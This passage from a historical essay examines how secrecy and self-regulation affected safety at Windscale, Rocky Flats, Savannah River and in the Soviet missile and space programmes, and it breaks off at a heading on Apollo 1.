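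When a Labour member, Harold Davies, asked for a completely independent committee, Macmillan replied that all the real experts worked for the Authority in one way or another. This was close to the truth, because all the country's nuclear work had been put into a single organisation. Macmillan had turned to Sir Alexander Fleck, chairman of the chemical company ICI, who had general scientific knowledge and experience of running dangerous plants. Fleck chaired three committees, on the Authority's organisation, its health and safety arrangements and the technical lessons. They found that the Authority's production branch was overstretched and short of senior staff, and recommended a central health and safety branch. The Authority adopted the recommendation and never restarted either reactor.

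### Inspectors for everyone else

According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UKAEA's first 50 years*, plans for an independent inspectorate existed before the fire, and the fire sped them up. In 1959 Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act, which required anyone who wanted to build or run a reactor to get a licence from a minister. The minister could set conditions on the reactor's design and operation and revoke the licence, and inspectors would check compliance. This gave the new inspectorate a form of stop authority over civilian power stations.

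The Act did not apply to the Atomic Energy Authority. Lord Mills, the minister of power, defended the exemption in the Lords in November 1958. He said that the Authority's work was mainly experimental, that inspectors would have to be as expert as its own scientists, and that delays would hamper the work unless the inspectorate were much larger. He added that the Authority already had a legal duty to prevent radiation injuries and was carrying out Fleck's recommendations (Hansard, 1958). Reginald Maudling made the same case to the Commons in February 1959, quoting the Latin saying about who will guard the guards (Hansard, 1959).

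The shortage of experts was real. The first chief inspector, Major-General S. W. Joslin, had himself come from the Authority (Hansard, 1959). But the claim about experiments did not fit the production plants. The government had begun building Calder Hall on the Windscale site in 1953 (World Nuclear Association, *Nuclear Development in the United Kingdom*). The Authority was running reactors there of the same basic type as the power stations that now needed licences, so an inspector competent to judge the power stations could also have judged Calder Hall. The duty to prevent injuries was no substitute for licensing, because the Authority had already been under that duty when the reactor caught fire.

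In place of a licence, the prime minister would direct the Authority to follow the inspectors' codes "so far as practicable" and to keep the licensing department informed, so the inspectors could learn what the Authority was doing but not stop it. The AEC had made a similarly qualified promise about its own reactors.

The 1959 Act was a lasting reform for civilian nuclear power, but for the plants that made weapons material, the changes after the fire only improved self-regulation. When Parliament replaced the Act in 1965, it kept the Authority's exemption from licensing in the opening provision, *Control of certain nuclear installations and operations*. Windscale's main plants came under licensing only in 1971, the year after a criticality accident there. This happened because the government moved them to a new state company, British Nuclear Fuels, which the exemption did not cover. The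 Authority's remaining sites stayed exempt until 1990.

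## Rocky Flats: two plutonium fires twelve years apart

On 11 September 1957, eighteen days before the waste tank exploded at Mayak, plutonium scrap caught fire at Rocky Flats, where Dow Chemical made warhead parts for the AEC. The AEC made some of the changes that investigators recommended. In May 1969, a much larger fire of the same kind spread through the plant's main plutonium buildings and nearly burned through the roof.

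### The fire of 1957

The more surface a piece of plutonium has for its weight, the more easily it ignites, so lathe turnings and casting scraps can catch fire on their own. The metal burns without flame or smoke until it lights something else. *The 1969 Rocky Flats Fire* (Campbell, 2022) counts 602 reported fires at the plant between 1955 and March 1971, most of them small. Of the 602, 374 were in plutonium areas.

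The designers of Building 71 (later 771) meant it to be fireproof. They used concrete and left out sprinklers, partly because water can help start a chain reaction in plutonium. Then the weapons programme needed to work with a more reactive form of the metal before a new building for it was ready. According to the Department of Energy's *The September 1957 Rocky Flats Fire*, Dow set up a temporary workshop in Room 180. This workshop, the clearest evidence of haste in either fire, had gloveboxes made largely of Plexiglas, a plastic that burns, because glass ones were hard to seal without breaking.

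At 10:10 p.m., two guards found a glovebox burning in that room. Firefighters arrived within two minutes but spent at least ten more minutes putting on protective clothing and arguing about whether to use water. A fire lieutenant wanted to, but a production supervisor and a radiation specialist refused because they feared a chain reaction. Carbon dioxide failed, and at 10:37 the crew tried water, which put out the fire in the room in about a minute.

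By then the exhaust filters upstairs were burning. Staff had turned the fans to high speed to protect people from fumes, and the draught strengthened the fire. The 620 filters were flammable. ChemRisk's *Task 3&4 Final Draft Report* (1992), a study for the state of Colorado, quotes Dow's investigators, who wrote that this danger was well known but that no other filter on the market trapped plutonium well enough. Heat detectors near the filters should have raised an alarm and shut off the fans, but staff had blocked them earlier to "eliminate operating difficulties." At 10:39 unburned gases exploded in the exhaust system. The filters burned until about two in the morning.

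Nobody was seriously injured, and the property damage came to $818,600. Campbell puts the release at 4 to 25 grams of plutonium. He cites a newspaper report of the fire from two days later, which gave the damage as $50,000. But according to Albright and O'Neill's *The Lessons of Nuclear Secrecy at Rocky Flats*, neither the public nor the state government learned that a large amount of plutonium had escaped. The federal government had not yet confirmed that the plant handled plutonium.

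### What the AEC fixed and what production undid

A committee of Dow officials and one AEC fire engineer investigated, so the producer and its customer were again judging their own work. The committee's recommendations were still sensible.

| Recommendation in 1957 | Position in May 1969 |
|---|---|
| Flame-resistant filters | Done: glass-fibre filters in several stages had replaced the flammable ones |
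| No flammable materials in gloveboxes | Not done: Plexiglas windows remained, and the plant had added about 530 tonnes of combustible shielding |
| Separate storage and production areas | Not done: workers still stored plutonium in the production lines |
| Better sprinklers and fire protection | Partly done: sprinklers worked on the second floor of Buildings 776 and 777, but crews were still installing them on the first |
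| Research on plutonium and metal fires | Partly done: the AEC expanded its research, but its firefighting rules still allowed water only as a last resort |

After the 1957 fire, the AEC replaced the filters, and the new ones greatly limited the release in 1969. Albright and O'Neill's claim that the plant simply ignored the lessons of 1957, in a climate of secrecy and pressure for production, is therefore too strong for the filters, but it fits the gloveboxes better. The AEC had a technical excuse for delaying sprinklers, because it feared that water would damage the filters, but it remained undecided for twelve years.

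From 1957, weapons designers switched from a solid bomb core made mostly of uranium to a hollow one made mostly of plutonium. The National Park Service's *National Register of Historic Places Registration Form* notes that the new core needed far more machining, which would also have produced more turnings. The plant nearly doubled in size by 1962. Most of the new work went into Buildings 776 and 777, adjoining buildings separated by a concrete wall. In 1961 managers removed the wall to fit in more equipment. Conveyors linked several hundred gloveboxes, and the Department of Energy's *Spontaneous Heating and Pyrophoricity* (1994) describes the two buildings as essentially one large room with almost no fire breaks.

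The plant had another warning in October 1965. A worker struck a blocked drain pipe with a steel punch, and plutonium in the pipe sparked and caught fire. The fire lasted at most 90 seconds, but the ventilation spread smoke through the two buildings. Dow's investigators found that 15 employees had inhaled significant amounts of plutonium, while a later account gives 25, some with up to 17 times the permitted amount in their lungs. The fire happened on a Friday, and nearly all production resumed on Monday.

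The shielding in the table was itself a safety measure. Workers were receiving too much neutron radiation, so in 1968 the plant spent $3.5 million on panels of Plexiglas and Benelex, a dense wood-based board. The panels reduced the doses, but a 1967 report had already found that Benelex keeps burning once lit, and a storage cabinet made of the two materials kept the heat detectors beneath the plutonium from working properly. The AEC's investigators later found that the plant's fire experts advised managers only "when called upon". No central safety organisation had the job of weighing radiation and fire risks together.

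Complacency seems to explain these decisions better than secrecy does. Between 1966 and May 1969 the plant's fire department received reports of 164 fires, 31 of them involving plutonium, and staff had put them all out. The AEC had no good estimate of how many plutonium fires went unreported. Secrecy did remove outside pressure to act on the 1957 findings, but the people making the decisions had those findings.

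### The fire of 1969

Workers in Building 776 washed oily plutonium scrap, pressed it into briquettes of about 1.5 kilograms and kept them in open cans until they could melt them down. On Sunday 11 May 1969, a briquette probably ignited inside a shielded cabinet and set the cabinet on fire. Briquettes of this type had never ignited at the plant before, although other forms of plutonium had. Engineers and guards walked through the area about ten minutes before the alarm reached the fire station at 2:27 p.m. By then the fire had been burning for a long time.

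The ventilation spread the fire. Smoke clogged the filters serving the first line of gloveboxes, and a neighbouring system began to draw the air the other way, which pulled the fire along an overhead conveyor and into a second line. Heat damaged all four stages of the neighbouring system's filters, and some unfiltered smoke escaped. The glovebox windows supplied about half of the fire's heat and the plutonium less than a twentieth. The main fuel was therefore the kind of flammable material whose removal was recommended in 1957.

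Thirty-three firefighters and guards fought the fire, some of the guards without formal training. They could see almost nothing through the smoke, and the burning plutonium sparked when water hit it. The fire captain tried carbon dioxide, then switched to water within ten minutes of the alarm. This was a serious risk, because the two buildings held about 3,400 kilograms of plutonium and water could have started a chain reaction that killed the crew. Campbell says none occurred because the plutonium was cautiously spaced, the crew sprayed carefully, and they were lucky. The water also turned the loose plutonium oxide into a crust, which kept it from spreading. One firefighter inhaled a significant amount of plutonium while changing his breathing equipment.

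The crew contained the fire by 6:40 p.m. Part of the roof had softened, and firefighters had sprayed it from above. If the fire had burned through the roof, smoke would have escaped unfiltered. Major ventilation systems kept running, which the AEC's investigators thought had helped keep the plutonium inside. Cold War Patriots' *Talk to Terrie Nuclear Weapons Workers Prevent Chernobyl-Like Catastrophe Part 2* says instead that a fire truck backed into a power pole and luckily stopped the fans. The investigators' version is better documented, but in both versions the outcome depended partly on chance.

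General Edward Giller, who directed the AEC's military work, wrote to Colorado's governor in 1969 that all but one of the filter systems had worked as designed. In October 1970, he told a House subcommittee that firefighters might not have been able to contain a slightly larger fire, and that contamination could then have covered hundreds of square miles, Albright and O'Neill report. The plant had no plan for contamination on that scale. Its emergency planner told the investigators that serious off-site contamination was impossible, and that if it were possible, the plant should not be where it was. A state task force concluded in 1975 that building the plant so close to Denver had been a mistake.

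The actual release was between 0.14 and 0.9 grams of plutonium, far less than in 1957. The AEC first estimated the cost at $45 million, but the final figure was about $26 million. The plant could not make bomb cores for several months.

The changes after the 1969 fire went much further than those after the 1957 fire. The plant filled gloveboxes with nitrogen so that plutonium could not burn in them, installed sprinklers and fire walls, and moved stored plutonium into vaults. It slowly removed the Plexiglas and Benelex from production areas. Schreiber and Clark (2021) add in *Rocky Flats Plant Fires* that the AEC and its successor built new plutonium buildings at Rocky Flats and Los Alamos with such fires in mind. One probable reason for the difference is that the 1969 fire stopped production for months, whereas some work had resumed in Building 71 before the end of 1957. The 1969 fire also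 drew outside scrutiny.

### Plutonium beyond the fence

After the fire two independent scientists, Edward Martell and S. E. Poet, tested surface soil around the plant and found orders of magnitude more plutonium than the plant's measured releases to the air would have produced. In January 1970 Martell and several colleagues wrote to the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg. A month later the AEC answered in a press release that wind had probably carried the plutonium from leaking drums of waste oil, and that the public had no cause for concern. Geesamen (1972), in *Plutonium and Public Health*, thought this answer distorted both the origin of the contamination and its importance for health.

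Before the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued the press release, it had already assigned its own laboratory to survey the soil. The resulting report, *Plutonium in Soil Around the Rocky Flats Plant* (1970), covers samples from 33 sites up to 40 miles away. The highest reading outside the plant was about 2 curies per square kilometre, compared with about 0.0015 from weapons-test fallout. Levels fell quickly with distance, but the laboratory could trace the plant's plutonium for about eight miles. It estimated that 2.6 curies lay on land the AEC did not control.

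Martell and Poet were therefore right that plutonium had left the site, and the AEC was largely right about its source. The contamination stretched east, the direction the wind usually blows there. On the day of the 1969 fire, the wind blew mostly from the north-north-east, which would have carried any plutonium from the fire towards the south-south-west.

The drums leaked because of neglect rather than an accident. From 1958 Dow stored more than 5,200 of them in an open field, about 3,570 containing oil contaminated with plutonium. In 1970 Dow told the state health department that it had realised in 1964 that some were leaking. In 1971 a Dow committee dated the first leak to July 1959. Dow had installed a centrifuge in 1957 to treat such oil, but it worked poorly. Short of time and money, Dow then built a distillation system from surplus equipment, but the system corroded within months.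 Workers removed the drums in 1967 and 1968, which exposed the soil to high winds. The plant did not finish covering the soil with asphalt until November 1969.

Dow estimated that about 86 grams of plutonium, or about 6 curies, had leaked, which was probably too low. *Transuranium Elements Around the Rocky Flats Plant* uses the AEC laboratory's measurements to give 8.6 curies in the soil on the site alone. A later state study, *Historical Public Exposures Studies on Rocky Flats*, considered an upper limit of 58 curies.

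The plant's defenders have a good case on public health. None of 175 soil samples from private and municipal land exceeded the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) proposed screening level. ChemRisk searched classified and open records and found no major release that was likely to have harmed people off the site and that the plant had not already reported to the authorities or the public. Albright and O'Neill, who strongly criticise the plant's secrecy, accept the state researchers' conclusion that the public faced few health risks from the plutonium. That research did not cover the plant's workers. Giller's own testimony also shows that the 1969 fire posed more than a small risk, even though the release was small.

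### The raid and the end of production

For years the weapons plants maintained that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 exempted them from environmental regulation. This argument held until opponents challenged it in court in the mid-1980s, according to the encyclopedia entry *Rocky Flats Nuclear Facility*. At about the same time, employees told the FBI about possible crimes at Rocky Flats. On 6 June 1989, FBI and EPA agents raided the plant, which Rockwell International had run since 1975.

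In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes, some of them under the Clean Water Act, and accepted an $18.5 million fine, according to the Department of Energy and the encyclopedia entry. The company had a partial excuse, since the weapons plants had claimed for much of the plant's life that such laws did not apply to them. Some of the grand jurors who had investigated the case thought the settlement too lenient. The jurors wrote their own report, but the judge sealed it and later released only an edited version. The sealing reflected the normal secrecy of grand jury proceedings rather than classification, but it made it harder for the public to judge whether the plea matched the evidence. Neighbours sued separately in a class action.

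Production continued after the raid until November 1989, when Energy Secretary James Watkins suspended plutonium work so that the plant could correct its safety deficiencies. A new contractor replaced Rockwell in January 1990. The suspension was supposed to be temporary, but in 1992 President George H. W. Bush cancelled the warhead that had been the plant's main work, and the Department of Energy switched Rocky Flats from production to cleanup.

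## Savannah River: decades of reactor incidents at a plant that regulated itself

In August 1988, ten months before the raid on Rocky Flats, operators at the Savannah River plant in South Carolina restarted a reactor, and it did not behave as their engineer had calculated. They kept raising its power for about twenty hours without understanding the discrepancy. The reactor was never out of control and no one was injured, but the restart drew Congress's attention to the plant's history. Du Pont, which ran the plant for the Department of Energy (DOE), had a list of thirty incidents going back to 1957, some of them much more dangerous than this one.

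### The restart of P-Reactor

P-Reactor made tritium, which increases the explosive power of nearly all American warheads. About 5.5 percent of any stock of tritium decays each year, so the weapons programme needed a steady supply, and Savannah River's three working reactors were the only source. On 10 April 1988 DOE shut P-Reactor down to check its earthquake bracing. *Ineffective Management and Oversight of DOE's P-reactor at Savannah River* (Peach, 1988), presented to Congress by its audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes day by day what followed. Officials expected the shutdown to last two weeks, but the work took four months. Throughout that time the core held about 70 percent of the tritium it was due to make. The plant had never before had a reactor shut down for so long with so much tritium in its core.

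Tritium decays into helium-3, which absorbs neutrons and so makes a chain reaction harder to start. Just under 2 percent of the tritium would have decayed in four months. Nobody at Du Pont or DOE considered this. Du Pont's procedures called for a second person to check the start-up calculation when the fuel or other contents had changed, and officials saw no need for a second check because nobody had touched the core. DOE's readiness review covered the bracing but not the core. The engineer who made the calculation also misjudged the effect of leftover fission products and omitted three control rods that were still in the reactor.

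On Sunday 7 August the operators began withdrawing the control rods, which absorb neutrons, to start a self-sustaining chain reaction. The engineer had predicted that this would happen at a gauge setting of 1,700. The rods passed that setting shortly after eleven in the morning, but the reaction did not become self-sustaining until noon, at a setting of 700. The supervisor and the engineer discussed the error briefly. Operators had seen wrong predictions before, and the other instruments looked normal, so they carried on while the engineer rechecked his figures.

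The gap was about four dollars of reactivity, a measure of how far a reactor is from a steady chain reaction. Most neutrons appear the instant an atom splits, but a small fraction appear later, and that delay gives operators time to control the reactor. At one dollar above a steady reaction, the immediate neutrons can sustain the chain reaction on their own, and the power climbs too fast to control. Operators normally raise power by adding a few cents. Four dollars was about one and a half times the plant's largest previous discrepancy and almost three times the amount that would force a commercial reactor to shut down.

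The reactor was less reactive than predicted, which posed no immediate danger, but the unknown cause might suddenly disappear. If four dollars of reactivity had returned at once, the surge would have damaged the reactor before anyone could stop it. A Du Pont superintendent who heard about the gap that evening did not think it was a safety issue, because he knew of no way for so much reactivity to disappear and then return. He turned out to be right, but at the time he could not have explained the loss.

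By Monday morning the reactor had reached 90 percent of its authorised power. Then its power began to fall as xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, built up. The operators withdrew more rods, and a supervisor they telephoned at home during the night told them to continue. But the xenon built up faster than the procedures allowed them to compensate, and they shut the reactor down at about five on Tuesday morning.

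News of the missed prediction travelled slowly:

| Who learned of it | When | How |
|---|---|---|
| Du Pont's operations superintendent | Sunday evening, 7 August | A routine weekly telephone call |
| DOE's local office | Tuesday morning, 9 August | Reading the control room's log books after the shutdown |
| Chairman of DOE's outside advisory committee on nuclear safety | A week after DOE | A newspaper reporter told him |

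That chairman was John Ahearne, a former head of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). He complained to the local manager, who he thought had agreed to share such news, and suggested that any independent board Congress created might need more power than the bills at the time would give it.

On Tuesday a physicist at Du Pont's laboratory traced about two dollars of the gap to helium 3. Du Pont presented this explanation to DOE's local office at 4 p.m., and by 6 p.m. the two had agreed to restart the reactor. The office's safety branch lacked the expertise to check the analysis, and nobody had yet written down the method. The office knew that the engineer had made other errors but did not ask how large they were. It learned only on 15 August that the whole gap was four dollars. DOE headquarters had its own safety staff at the plant, but the local manager told the GAO that he had neglected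 to invite them to the meeting.

The next day, with the reactor running again, the power drifted upwards by between 0.5 and 2 percent, and an operator corrected it. Early reports made this sound much worse. Physics Today's *DOE Wants New Weapons Reactors to Replace Aging, Troubled Ones* described a "power spike" and quoted fears of a tragedy if the reactor had been running at higher power. Forrest Remick, who had led a subcommittee that investigated the incident, compared the drift to a car's cruise control letting the speed rise from 50 to 51 miles an hour in *No "Runaway," No Cover-Up at Savannah River* (1988). He added that automatic systems would have corrected the drift at 4 percent and shut the reactor down at 6. The GAO also concluded that neither the failed start nor the drift had endangered workers or the public, although seven weeks later nobody had found the cause of the drift.

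A team from DOE's headquarters safety office began investigating on 12 August. It found that the reactor's staff would do the same again in the same situation, and recommended a shutdown. Ernest Baynard, who headed the office, could order one only if he found a "clear and present danger." He told the GAO that on 16 August he had asked his staff to prepare the order. His team did not know this. It believed that DOE had already decided to send Du Pont a stern letter, felt pushed into supporting that decision, and withdrew its recommendation, so Baynard dropped the order. The local office sent the letter on 17 August, and the reactor was then shut down on Du Pont's own recommendation. DOE's safety office therefore had a form of stop authority, but confusion and a high threshold kept it from using it.

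The incident posed no danger, but the GAO was still concerned because nobody in the control room could have known that at the time. Commercial reactor operators had to compare the predicted and actual starting points and act on any large difference, but Savannah River's procedures gave no guidance on this. DOE reviewers had asked for better training in reactor physics in 1981 and 1986, and for better operating limits in 1986. Both improvements were delayed by "higher priority work" and would not be ready until 1989. In September, Richard Starostecki, a senior safety official DOE had recruited from the NRC, wrote that some of the department's managers had an attitude similar to that in the space programme before the shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986.

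### The list of thirty incidents

Senator John Glenn's Committee on Governmental Affairs and a House subcommittee under Mike Synar held a joint hearing on the restart on 30 September 1988. Robert Alvarez, then one of Glenn's investigators, recalls in *Savannah River* (2022) that someone slipped him a copy of the list of thirty incidents the day before the hearing, after an interview with DOE safety experts. The committees made the list a centrepiece of the hearing, and the New York Times followed with three months of front-page stories about the weapons plants.

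G. C. Ridgely, a Du Pont supervisor, had written the list as an internal memorandum in 1985. It covered the "reactor incidents of greatest significance" since 1957, and he blamed many of them on "gross procedural violations," according to Physics Today's *Perils of Aging US Weapons Plants Stir Outrage and Fear*. In 1960, operators restarting a reactor let its power rise at more than 12 times the safe rate. In 1970, two fuel rods melted and contaminated the inside of a reactor.

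In another memorandum, written when he retired in 1981, the Du Pont engineer Frederick Christensen described a 1965 coolant leak during which "one trained man stood between us and disaster." A foreman tried to stop the leak by shutting off the flow of water to the reactor, but a senior supervisor prevented him, realising that steam might build up and cause an explosion.

*Source Rod Failure and Subsequent Decontamination* (Longtin, 1973) gives the fullest account of a melting in 1970. On 9 November, a rod of antimony and beryllium, which supplied neutrons for testing instruments, melted above K Reactor. This may be the event on Ridgely's list, with the kind of rod misdescribed, or a separate one. During a routine replacement, workers left the rod hanging in air, where its own radioactivity heated it, and after about 14 minutes its aluminium casing melted. The rod released 80,000 curies into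 the reactor room. A radiation alarm sounded, but staff silenced it and did not investigate for about three hours. The filters worked well, and only about 0.003 curies reached the outside air. The clean-up took three months and 850 people, none of whom received an excessive dose, according to Du Pont.

The public could buy Longtin's report for three dollars in 1973, so Du Pont and the AEC had not hidden every serious incident. A determined reader could have learned a good deal, but outsiders had no summary that collected such events and showed how often operators had broken the rules.

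Du Pont's defenders thought the press had misread the list. *Reactor On*, a history of the reactors that Reed, Swanson and Gillett wrote for DOE, says the list was meant to show that serious incidents had largely ended after the early years, and that an earlier government document had already summarised most of them. Remick, who served on the plant's safety advisory committee, says the list was made because the committee had asked staff to learn from past experience. He also says that most of the incidents happened in the 1960s and 1980s, which fits poorly with the claim that serious incidents had largely ended after the early years. According to both accounts, Ridgely was not a whistle-blower. Staff presented the list to the committee in 1986, and a National Academy of Sciences panel saw it later.

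Remick was also right that none of the thirty incidents had caused a known radiation injury, but routine work at the plant may still have harmed workers. Alvarez writes that an unpublished Du Pont study had found more leukaemia among the workers than expected, and that government researchers later linked the leukaemia deaths to radiation.

### Where the reports stopped

Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the AEC from 1961 to 1971, could not recall being told of many of the incidents. Du Pont's chairman, Richard Heckert, replied to such statements at a press conference on 11 October 1988, saying that the company had duly notified the government's regional offices and calling the criticism "a bum rap." DOE admitted that it and its predecessors had withheld reports of serious accidents from the public.

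Seaborg and Heckert could both have been telling the truth. According to Remick, Du Pont had run a formal system for reporting reactor incidents since 1967 and had sent DOE and its predecessors daily, monthly and half-yearly reports. The reports went to federal officials in South Carolina, and few seem to have gone further. Robert Seamans, who headed the agency that owned the plants after the AEC and before DOE, suggested to Physics Today that local managers may have held them back to avoid worrying their superiors, alarming the neighbours, getting the operators blamed, or raising doubts about the supply of plutonium and tritium. He was speculating, but each motive would be a reason to withhold reports even from an official cleared to know everything. The managers could use classification as an excuse, and they were used to secrecy, but the law did not require them to keep the head of the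 AEC uninformed.

Local officials could also withhold an unclassified report. William Lawless, a DOE engineer at the plant, wrote one criticising the storage of nuclear waste there. His superiors never declared it final, which kept it from routine release, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DOE and its own nuclear waste*. His former superior said the information was too old and Du Pont had already adopted several of the recommendations. Lawless objected that outside experts had lost the chance to judge the report.

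Heckert's defence holds up better for the older incidents than for Du Pont's last years at the plant. In October 1987 technicians cut out a section of L-Reactor's coolant pipe because of a bad weld. The Los Angeles Times' *Reactor Defects Traced to Builder* reports that Du Pont waited until March 1988 to inspect the inside, and did not tell DOE about a crack there until December. The volume of paperwork was another weakness. DOE could learn of the power drift at P-Reactor only by reading a daily report, and nobody had defined which events were unusual enough to report by telephone.

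### What reviewers found after Chernobyl

Energy Secretary John Herrington had already ordered reviews of the production reactors in response to the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986. His most urgent concern was N-Reactor at Hanford, which, like the Chernobyl reactors, had a graphite core, water cooling and no containment dome. A DOE team examined it and concluded that no drastic action was necessary. Herrington then asked six nuclear plant specialists, often called the Roddis panel, for separate appraisals. They reported faulty equipment and "widespread complacency" among workers and managers, and before the end of 1986 the department had been advised to modify the reactor extensively or close it. DOE shut N-Reactor down in 1987 and made the closure permanent in 1988. The two reviews are a rare case of in-house and independent experts judging the same reactor, and the in-house team was more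 lenient.

A National Academy of Sciences committee led by Richard Meserve, a physicist and lawyer, reported on all the production reactors in October 1987. It found that DOE had failed to set clear safety guidelines, skimped on improving ageing equipment, and left its contractors largely unsupervised. About 200 reactor incidents had no identified cause or solution. The committee called safety oversight "ingrown and largely outside the scrutiny of the public." Physics Today's *Severe Accident Scenarios at Issue in DOE Plan to Restart Reactor* (1991) recounts that it proposed an external safety committee whose work would be mostly unclassified.

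A 1983 dispute over L-Reactor shows what the lack of fixed guidelines meant in practice. The Reagan administration wanted more weapons material, and Du Pont was preparing to restart the reactor after more than a decade on standby. DOE said it followed NRC standards "where appropriate." One of those standards limited the dose at a plant's boundary after a severe accident to 25 rem (0.25 sieverts). Cochran (1983), speaking for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, used Du Pont's own figures to calculate a dose of 220 rem if the whole core melted. The calculation was deliberately pessimistic, assuming weather that would be worse only one time in 200, but the NRC judged commercial reactors the same way.

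DOE answered that no credible accident could melt more than 3 percent of the core, which put the dose well below the limit. Thomas Cochran pointed out that DOE and Du Pont had assumed a full meltdown in earlier studies. In the memorandum behind the new argument, Du Pont also warned that its estimates were too preliminary for absolute decisions about safety. DOE might have been right about the odds, but it judged its own argument, whereas a power company would have had to persuade the NRC. L-Reactor restarted in 1985.

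In 1986 an assessment found that the emergency cooling systems might not supply enough water in an accident, and DOE cut the reactors' power by a quarter that November. According to Reed and colleagues, an Academy panel lowered the limit to about half of normal full power early in 1987. A third cut followed in February 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Again Cuts Carolina Reactor Power* reports that Du Pont's scientists had insisted on it after finding a fundamental error in calculations that had justified the operating levels for decades. Savannah River's managers called the cut "routine." Du Pont's internal safety work deserves some credit, since its own staff found the error and pressed for action. Until then, however, the plant had relied on the faulty calculations with no outside body checking them.

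The GAO had been recommending independent oversight since 1981. That year, a DOE task force on the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania nuclear power plant, concluded that the department relied too heavily on its contractors to judge safety. DOE resisted the GAO's advice until the Academy's review, and then created Ahearne's advisory committee. The GAO considered the committee an extension of DOE, and the GAO's case for independent oversight became stronger when Ahearne had to learn about P-Reactor from the press. Congress created a separate safety board for the weapons plants in the autumn of 1988.

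### Tritium and the delayed repairs

Herrington conceded that safety had often given way to production schedules and that relations between DOE's managers and the plant operators had become "too cozy." A 1980 assessment had found that a quarter of the reactors' heat exchangers were beyond repair and many instruments were obsolete. The government paid for a large restoration programme, but it also ordered higher power levels and more plutonium. Remick blamed Congress for failing to fund known needs, but also cited "some admitted complacency" after more than 30 years of successful operation.

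Production pressure explains the postponed improvements better than it explains the operators' conduct in the control room on 7 August. The GAO mentions no deadline that kept them from pausing. They had started these reactors many times, had seen wrong predictions before, and did not recognise that this error was different. It is harder to tell whether production pressure led DOE to decide to restart within a day. The country needed tritium, but DOE officials had also accepted an unchecked explanation from a contractor they were used to trusting.

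In October 1988 DOE's undersecretary, Joseph Salgado, spoke of "a moral obligation to rectify past sins" and postponed P-Reactor's restart until late 1989 (Los Angeles Times, *Steps for 'Rectifying Past Sins' to Delay Restart of A-Plant*). He said that tritium supplies were adequate, although Pentagon sources were warning of a critical shortage by the following summer. In January 1989 operators damaged K Reactor's cooling system during a routine test because a valve was in the wrong position. *Du Pont Blamed for Reactor Damage* (Peterson, 1989) reports that DOE's investigators called the mishap "symptomatic of systemic problems." Du Pont, which had announced in 1987 that it would leave, handed the plant to Westinghouse in April 1989.

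By 1991 DOE had reportedly spent more than $2 billion on new equipment, training and safety reviews, and planned to run K Reactor at no more than 30 percent of its normal maximum power. K Reactor ran again for tests in 1992. In 1993 DOE ordered that neither K Reactor nor L Reactor be kept ready to restart, and none of the three reactors returned to regular production.

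## Apollo 1 and the hidden Soviet space disasters

The weapons plants were both rushed and secret, and the space race helps to separate the effects of the two. Both countries hurried, but NASA, the American civilian space agency, worked largely in public, while the Soviet space programme grew out of the missile programme and kept its secrecy.

| Accident | Deaths | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
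| Missile explosion at Baikonur, 24 October 1960 | At least 92 | One marshal's death, in an invented plane crash; the real story in 1989 |
| Chamber fire in Moscow, 23 March 1961 | 1 | Nothing until 1986 |
| Apollo 1 fire in Florida, 27 January 1967 | 3 | The deaths at once, the official findings in April 1967 |
| Soyuz 1 crash, 24 April 1967 | 1 | The death and a one-line cause at once, most details decades later |

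### The missile explosion of 1960

The R-16 was a new Soviet missile, designed to reach the United States and to be ready for launch faster than earlier missiles. Its first flight was due in July 1961, but according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, moved it up to beat the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution on 7 November 1960.

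According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, the crew at Baikonur, the launch site in Kazakhstan, fuelled the missile on 23 October with poisonous, corrosive propellants that ignite on contact with each other. Fuel leaked at more than 140 drops a minute, which managers judged acceptable. Then a wiring fault burst the wrong set of seals and let propellant into the lines leading to the first-stage engines. The missile could then stay fuelled for two days at most. The crew had no procedure for draining it, and draining would have ruined it for another attempt. General Konstantin Gerchik, the head of the launch site, later said his team had proposed draining it anyway but their superiors refused.

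The next day technicians ran several tests and repairs on the fuelled missile at the same time. They left the switch that started its systems in sequence at its post-launch setting. By the time anyone noticed, others had connected the batteries and opened the second stage's seals. Someone then turned the switch back to zero, and as it turned, it triggered the command to start the second-stage engine. The engine burned through the first stage's fuel tank directly below. About 250 people were close by, including Nedelin, who was sitting within 20 metres of the missile.

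Safety rules required all but essential staff to leave once the missile was fuelled. Gerchik could not enforce the rules against Nedelin, who was his superior and chaired the commission overseeing the test. Witnesses recalled that the Kremlin called at least twice that day to ask when the missile would fly. Official records list 92 dead, and some later estimates are well above 100.

Leonid Brezhnev, the future Soviet leader, arrived with a team of investigators the following morning and told the staff that he did not intend to punish anyone. His commission's secret inquiry found that the control system could start the engine at the wrong time, and that resetting the switch before connecting the batteries would have prevented the fire. The commission also blamed managers for overconfidence and recommended further tests of the control system, a review of the order of launch preparations, and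 better safety measures. But it did not challenge the schedule, and wanted the launch pad repaired within 15 days and testing resumed in November.

Secrecy also hindered medical treatment. Officials refused to tell the local hospital which chemical had poisoned the survivors until doctors had asked several times. Officials also advised relatives to say that the dead had been in a plane crash.

### The death of Valentin Bondarenko

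Five months later Valentin Bondarenko, a 24-year-old trainee cosmonaut, was finishing a long isolation exercise in a sealed chamber with extra oxygen. He cleaned his skin with alcohol-soaked cotton wool and threw the wool away without looking. It landed on a hot plate and caught fire, and the flames spread to his clothes. The pressure difference held the door shut, and the doctor on duty needed several minutes to open it. Bondarenko died of his burns within hours.

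Nothing suggests that a deadline caused the fire, but the first human spaceflight was less than three weeks away, which gave officials a reason to keep the death quiet. *Uncovering Soviet Disasters* (Oberg, 1988) describes how the death gradually became public. A fellow cosmonaut's 1977 book included a sketch of "young Valentin" with no hint that he had died. In 1984 an emigrant surgeon published his memory of treating a burned trainee, and two years later the newspaper Izvestia named Bondarenko. Oberg mentions no inquiry and no change to the chambers, so this case is poor evidence either way on whether secret programmes learned from accidents.

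### Apollo 1

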